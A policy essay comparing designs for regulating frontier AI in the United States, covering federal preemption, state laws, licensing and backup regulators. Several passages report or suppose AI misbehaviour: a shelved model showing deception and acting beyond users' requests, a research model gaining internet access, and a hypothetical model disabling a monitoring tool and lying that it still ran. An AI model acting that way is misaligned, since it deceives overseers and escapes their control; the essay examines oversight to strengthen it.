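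The senators had published no text and were still negotiating over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar said that any agreement must require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. The right to go to court protects developers from a false rejection only if judges rule quickly, because a model could lose its commercial value during a year-long lawsuit.

The most recent House plan would set minimum federal rules and let states go further. On 19 November, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes mandatory safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and "targeted emergency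 authority to stop dangerous models". This emergency power appears narrower than the one in the Senate talks, since it would require a serious and immediate danger, while the Senate's version could keep a model from ever being released.

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. In September, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found more willingness to regulate but no quick path to a law. Later that month, *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections concerned electricity costs. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors were still drafting its text on 19 November.

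These bills, like the vehicle bills, will lapse if Congress does not pass them by 3 January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the Democratic gains in the midterms to leave the patchwork of state laws in place, but thinks those gains could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

### The case for one national regime

In the executive order, the White House argues mainly that complying with a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" would be costly, especially for start-ups. That concern is reasonable for laws on hiring software, which thousands of small companies sell or use. It is much weaker for frontier laws, because the heaviest duties in SB 53 apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and few start-ups can afford to train a model above the law's computing threshold.

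Supporters in Congress rely more on arguments about competence and consistency. Obernolte said a clear federal framework would promote innovation while protecting Americans from emerging risks. Trahan's office said that transparency, auditing and whistleblower standards "belong and can be better implemented at the federal level". Cruz has framed the Senate talks around biological and nuclear threats, where the federal argument is strongest. A model that helped someone make a pathogen would endanger people in every state, and the information needed to test for that danger is often classified.

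Another argument is that state AI laws can affect people who had no vote on them. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers live. Chatbots used in Texas would then operate under rules made by California and New York legislators, whom Texans did not elect. This also weakens the complaint that companies face fifty sets of rules, since in practice they would follow one.

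### The case for keeping state powers

Defenders of state laws mostly doubt that Congress will pass rules, or revise them once it has. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake". He said the June draft would turn the current floor into a federal ceiling, and that states had been a backstop for two decades while Congress stalled. Brendan Steinhauser of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

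Support for state powers crosses party lines. Maloy said the SAFE AI outline leaves room for Utah to set its own safeguards. Forty attorneys general opposed an earlier Republican proposal for a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, according to EPIC, a privacy group. Colorado's attorney general was among them, although the state's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, supported the moratorium. According to UC Davis Graduate School of Management's *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*, states have led on AI legislation for the past five years, so a national regime would have to displace existing state laws.

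Ziosi argues that California can serve as a policy laboratory. In this view, governments know too little to write detailed rules, but waiting is also dangerous, so a state can require evidence now that Congress can use later. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, likewise calls mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Other states will learn little if California keeps its incident reports confidential and nobody analyses them.

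The states have also converged on similar rules without Congress. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to write and publish safety frameworks, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) thinks the state requirements could become a de facto national standard. A developer that reported every incident within 24 hours would meet the deadlines in both California and New York, at little extra cost. SB 53 also allows California's emergency services office to accept reports made under an equivalent federal rule, if one is adopted.

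The states' agreement on disclosure may not last, though. When Illinois's audits begin in 2028, they will be the first large difference between the state laws. If other states then set their own audit standards, developers might have to pay for several different audits of the same model, and the White House's complaint about a patchwork would become much more accurate.

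## Which lessons from cars, drones and medical devices apply to frontier AI

No American agency has clear legal power to stop a frontier model, so Congress is choosing how to regulate these models almost from scratch. The lessons from cars, drones and medical devices apply only where frontier models resemble them, and several of the differences affect how many regulators make sense.

### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

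Waymo opened one city at a time, so a fault in one could serve as a warning for the next. A developer can offer a new model to most of the world in a day. If one state refuses it, someone elsewhere can still use it to attack a hospital in that state. Fast release is therefore a reason to have one regulator whose orders cover the whole country. It also makes that regulator's mistakes more harmful, because everyone is exposed at once, which is a reason for a second review before release.

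Developers can recreate some of the caution of a city-by-city rollout by adding customers in stages. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reported that in June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 first to a short list of trusted partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". Early customers can reveal faults while few people are exposed, and one regulator can run such a trial as easily as fifty could. Staging doesn't work if the developer publishes the model's weights, the trained numbers that make it up, because nobody can withdraw the copies. If the model runs only on the developer's computers, the developer can switch it off for every customer far faster than a carmaker can complete a recall.

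Some of the danger from frontier AI comes before release. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that the models in the Hugging Face break-in were undergoing internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards. A regulator that looked only at products going on sale would have had nothing to review. A useful regulator therefore needs access to the company's own research. This favours regulation by the national government or the state where the company is based, rather than by the places where its customers live.

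Harm from frontier AI is also much harder to count. Researchers could compare Waymo with human drivers after 56.7 million miles, but there will never be nearly that many model releases. By the 3/n rule, 50 releases without a catastrophe are compatible with a risk of up to 6% per release. This weakens the argument for using states as laboratories. If California and Texas adopt different rules and neither has a catastrophe, regulators still won't know which rule was better.

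Rare catastrophes strengthen the case for requiring two reviewers to agree before a model is released. Suppose two reviewers disagree about a model, and releasing it before they settle the disagreement would gain $100 million if the model is safe and cause $100 billion of damage if it isn't. If the reviewers are equally likely to disagree about safe and unsafe models, releasing it is worthwhile only if fewer than about one model in 1,000 would cause the catastrophe. The dollar figures are invented, but any plausible ones would require catastrophic models to be rare. A single agency could apply the same rule by using two independent teams.

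Regulators can count near misses, such as a model that escapes its test environment. These will be rare, so it makes sense to collect them in one national database that several bodies can read. If California, New York and Illinois kept separate files, each would see only part of the pattern.

Long review queues are less likely for frontier AI than for medical devices because there are far fewer developers. Thousands of companies make medical devices, while *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimates that only a few can carry out frontier training runs, each managing one or two a year. Releases now come faster than that, but a regulator would still face perhaps a few dozen a year, compared with hundreds of AI devices at the FDA. That makes a second review practical. Complying with two regimes can also take little extra work. In May, OpenAI (2026) published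 a single document explaining how its practices match both California's law and the EU's code of practice. However, those are mainly rules about risk management and disclosure, and one document would be less likely to satisfy two regimes that required different tests.

But an agency that oversees five companies depends on them for most of its information, and its staff will look to them for their next jobs. Stigler's theory predicts that such a small group will organise easily. Rivalry may help, because one company can tell the regulator what another has left out. On balance, the small number of developers is a reason to have more than one regulator.

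Skilled evaluators are scarce in frontier AI too, which favours pooling them. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British regulation, suggests keeping the AI Security Institute as a separate source of expertise that informs an independent regulator. Several regulators could share one laboratory in the same way, but a danger it missed would get past all of them.

Models also change faster than rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks because developers adjust the model and the software around it. A national ceiling written into a statute would suit this technology badly, because states could not update their own rules while Congress waited. A single regulator could keep up if it could amend the terms of each approval, as NHTSA can for Zoox. If it could not, the speed of change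 would be a reason to prefer several rule-makers.

One model can also have thousands of uses, and existing regulators cover some of them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a company selling a medical AI system to an American hospital network. The FDA regulates the product that reads scans, but no federal rule covers the software that drafts documents, schedules appointments or coordinates the other programs. This favours having one body regulate the model and several regulate its uses. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* warns that a single regulator for all AI could conflict with the agencies that already have authority.

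### The argument over a licensing agency

In 2023, according to Brookings, Altman asked Congress for a new agency that would license AI work above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke those licences. Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and colleagues, 2023) made a fuller case for licensing. It proposed that governments first support safety standards and gather information, and require licences only for the most dangerous work, where other methods looked inadequate. A deployment licence would resemble the approval of a new drug. The paper argued that governments might also need to license development, because thieves could steal a model before release, staff could use it internally, and some models may never go on sale.

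There are precedents for licensing work before a product exists. Experimental aircraft in the United States need a special certificate before they fly. Laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register, assess their security and accept inspections. The Hugging Face break-in, which happened during development, has since supported the argument for licensing at that stage.

Anderljung and colleagues took no position on which agency should issue the licences, so their argument supports prior approval much more than centralization. They also warned in 2023 that licensing existing systems could be excessive, and that licensing would require expert staff and better tests than were available. Since then, the risks have grown more than the tests have improved, so giving one agency sole authority looks riskier than its supporters tend to admit.

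The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that limiting advanced AI to licensed companies only benefits incumbents. This objection seems weaker at the frontier, where the price of computing already keeps most newcomers out. It becomes stronger if the rule applies above a fixed amount of computation. If the price of computation halves every two and a half years, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost $25 million in five years, and the rule will cover companies that spend a quarter as much. California's vetoed SB 1047 largely avoided this problem by setting its threshold at $100 million in training costs. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as pragmatic compromises between the risks lawmakers care about and the things they can measure.

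Critics also accuse companies of asking for regulation in order to shape it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that they turn public fears into "private moats". Altman's request fits that description, but device makers also wanted the FDA to keep its reviewers, and that didn't make the reviews worthless. A better test is whether the licence would require incumbents to do more than they already do. If it required only documents they already write, it would burden newcomers without making the incumbents safer.

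Drug approval is also a flawed comparison for frontier AI. Carpenter and Ezell note in *An FDA for AI?* that the product a regulator would approve is hard to define, and that people disagree too deeply about the possible harms to estimate their probability. Unlike a drug maker testing one molecule in a trial, a frontier developer may change a model's instructions, tools and safeguards the week after approval.

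Licensing also raises legal questions that slow an agency down. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the government would have to define clearly when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model, because the Constitution requires fair procedure before the state takes that interest away. To withdraw a licence days before a launch, an agency would need an emergency procedure in the statute, with a prompt hearing afterwards.

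Divided oversight also has drawbacks. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) argues that separate enforcement authorities for privacy, copyright and other matters leave companies unsure where to report and create conflicts over jurisdiction. A common form sent to every authority at once would fix the reporting problem without merging the authorities. Conflicting orders are harder to fix. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) summarises an article by Cooper and Razis, who value states as laboratories for policy but consider a patchwork of state rules far from ideal when an activity crosses state lines, as the use of frontier models nearly always does.

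### What developers did without an order

According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, most frontier developers' safety policies name conditions for halting development. OpenAI halted work more than once in 2026. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it intended to deploy. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the Hugging Face break-in and to early evidence that a coming model called Astra might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack ability. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold after the pause. The company also admitted that its monitoring had not covered every run in which models used tools, and it estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing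 as the work it monitored.

OpenAI stopped again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. It confirmed this only after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported the decision. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking back.

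These costly decisions are good evidence that a developer will sometimes hold back without a legal order, but they don't show how often. The public hears about the releases that companies stop, and rarely about warnings that managers overruled. The August pause also came after a break-in, too late to prevent it.

The restraint was also uneven across companies. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, said its guardrails already prevented the behaviour that might require such a pause. Anthropic's models may have been safer, or its threshold for stopping may have been higher, but nobody outside the two companies could tell which. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, welcomed the September decision in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* but said that such choices should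 not depend only on a company's voluntary process.

An outside body with access to the company could have checked a good deal of what OpenAI said.

| What OpenAI said | How an outside body could check | What it might still miss |
|---|---|---|
| It paused the training for two weeks | Read the computing clusters' job records and power use | Work on computers that nobody listed |
| Staff are expected to pause an activity if they cannot rule out a serious alert as false within 30 minutes | Stage a violation and time the response | Violations that the detectors do not recognise |
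| A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order | Order a halt without warning | Whether managers would give the order in a real case |
| GPT-6.1 Astra fell short on safety | Repeat the tests on the stored model, and on earlier models | Behaviour that the model shows only outside tests |

Brundage and colleagues sort such checks into four levels of assurance. At the lowest, roughly the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they see more private information and look at the whole company. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the developer only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. So in 2026 an inspector could probably have confirmed that OpenAI had paused, but could not have ruled out deliberate concealment.

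### Four designs and their precedents

**A single licensing agency.** The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses American nuclear power plants, and states may not regulate their radiation safety. Congress created it in 1974 by splitting up an agency that both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The commission can close a plant, but it decides for itself whether to do so. In late 2001 its staff drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio by the end of the year for an inspection, then let the plant run until February. Workers soon found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin liner. The commission's inspector general concluded that the commission had allowed the delay largely to limit the company's losses.

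American emissions rules for new cars combine a national minimum with stricter state rules. Federal law bars states from writing their own standards, but it lets California do so if the Environmental Protection Agency grants a waiver. Other states may then adopt identical rules, so carmakers face two standards instead of fifty. A pure national minimum would let any state write stricter rules, but limiting that power to California keeps the system workable. The arrangement is politically fragile. In June 2025 Congress and the president cancelled three of the waivers, and California sued.

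One state's refusal to allow a frontier AI model could keep it out of the whole country, because the developer might not bother to run a separate service for the other states. If five states could each block a release, and each independently had a 20% chance of wrongly blocking a safe model, there would be a 67% chance that at least one blocked it. If the developer excluded only the states that refused, people there would still be exposed to the effects of what others did with the model.

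**One standard-setter with several evaluators.** Private firms audit American public companies, and since 2002 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board has set auditing standards and inspected the firms. Congress created the board after the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose auditor had earned more from Enron for other services than for the audit. Companies still pay their own auditors. The board found that the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion in 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023, although it chooses many audits because they look risky.

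Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. They would stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, require waiting periods when staff move between auditors and developers, and urgently look for other ways to pay auditors. The June draft in the House would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

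American workplace safety has lead regulators with a federal backup. More than twenty states and territories run their own programmes, which federal officials monitor and can take back. In 1991 a fire killed 25 workers at a chicken plant in Hamlet, North Carolina, where the company had locked exits and the state had never inspected. Federal inspectors resumed enforcement alongside the state's within two months, so the backup worked, but only after the deaths.

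Banking has a version that can act earlier. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) can recommend action to a bank's main federal regulator, and can act itself if that regulator does not respond adequately within 60 days. In an emergency, it can act without waiting. But this power is of limited use without information. Before the bank Washington Mutual failed in 2008, its main regulator resisted the FDIC's requests to send in FDIC examiners.

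| Design | Delay | False approval | Capture | Stopping a dangerous release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single licensing agency | Every release waits for one queue | Depends on one judgment | One target, but developers cannot shop around | Strong if the agency acts; nobody else can |
| National minimum, stricter states | Short at the minimum, longer if states add approvals | Lower if the strictest state's terms spread | A company must influence several governments | Stronger in the developer's home state than elsewhere |
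| One standard-setter, several evaluators | Short if there are enough evaluators | High if one certificate is enough and developers choose who gives it | Evaluators' fees are the weak point | Good only if the law requires a valid certificate |
| Lead regulator with a backup | A little longer than with one agency | Lower if the backup has its own evidence | A company must influence both bodies | Works even if the lead body does nothing |

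A backup regulator doesn't have to repeat the whole review. Suppose the lead regulator stops 80% of unsafe models and wrongly stops 20% of safe ones. Suppose too that the backup steps in only when the evidence is strong, and stops half of the unsafe models that the lead lets through and 5% of the safe ones. The backup would then cut the share of unsafe models that get through from 20% to 10%, and raise the share of safe models held up from 20% to 24%. Two full reviews would let through only 4% of unsafe models but hold up 36% of safe ones. These figures assume that the two regulators judge independently.

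### A serious finding one week before release

Suppose that seven days before a developer plans to release a model, staff discover that it switched off a monitoring tool during ordinary coding work inside the company and reported that the tool was still running. The safety team wants a month to investigate, while managers think a quick patch is enough. If the finding counted as a critical incident without imminent danger to life, California's current law would give the developer 15 days to report it, so the report could arrive eight days after the launch. Even with an earlier report, the state could not stop the launch.

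With a single licensing agency, the developer would report to that agency as a condition of its licence, and the agency could order a delay. An unlicensed release would stay blocked until the agency acted, perhaps for months, but a licensed one would go ahead unless the agency intervened, and nobody else would have the authority to step in. A court might order the agency to decide, but probably not within a week.

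Under a national minimum with stricter state laws, the report would go to the federal body and to any state that required its own copy. If the federal body did nothing, a state could stop the release only if its law gave it that power. California would be in the best position to use such a power, because many of the leading developers are there and an order could reach the company's own computers. A state with no developer could only keep the model from its own residents. New York's coming 72-hour deadline would at least get the report to the state before the launch.

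With one standard-setter and several evaluators, the developer's evaluator would learn first if its contract required immediate notice of such findings. The evaluator could then withdraw its certificate, and if the law required a valid one, the release would stop even if the standard-setter did nothing. But an evaluator that feared losing the client might accept the patch instead, and the standard-setter might not discover this until its next inspection, long after the launch. The rules would also have to prevent the developer from taking the patched model to another evaluator that Friday without disclosing the withdrawal.

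With a lead regulator and a backup, the developer would send both the same report on the first day. The law might give the lead regulator 72 hours to order a delay or publish its reasons for allowing the release. If it did neither, the backup could impose a hold from Thursday for, say, 14 days, and a judge could review the hold. The bank regulators' ordinary 60-day wait would end 53 days after the launch, so an AI version would need something like the FDIC's emergency power. The backup would also need its own engineers and direct access to the model. Otherwise, it would spend Thursday to Sunday requesting files from the lead regulator.

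The developer might also withhold what it found, as Cruise did in its crash report. An agency that relies on reports would then learn of the finding only from an employee, which is why the whistleblower protections in the state laws matter. An evaluator with continuous access to the company's monitoring records would be more likely to discover it, because it could notice the gap in the records itself.
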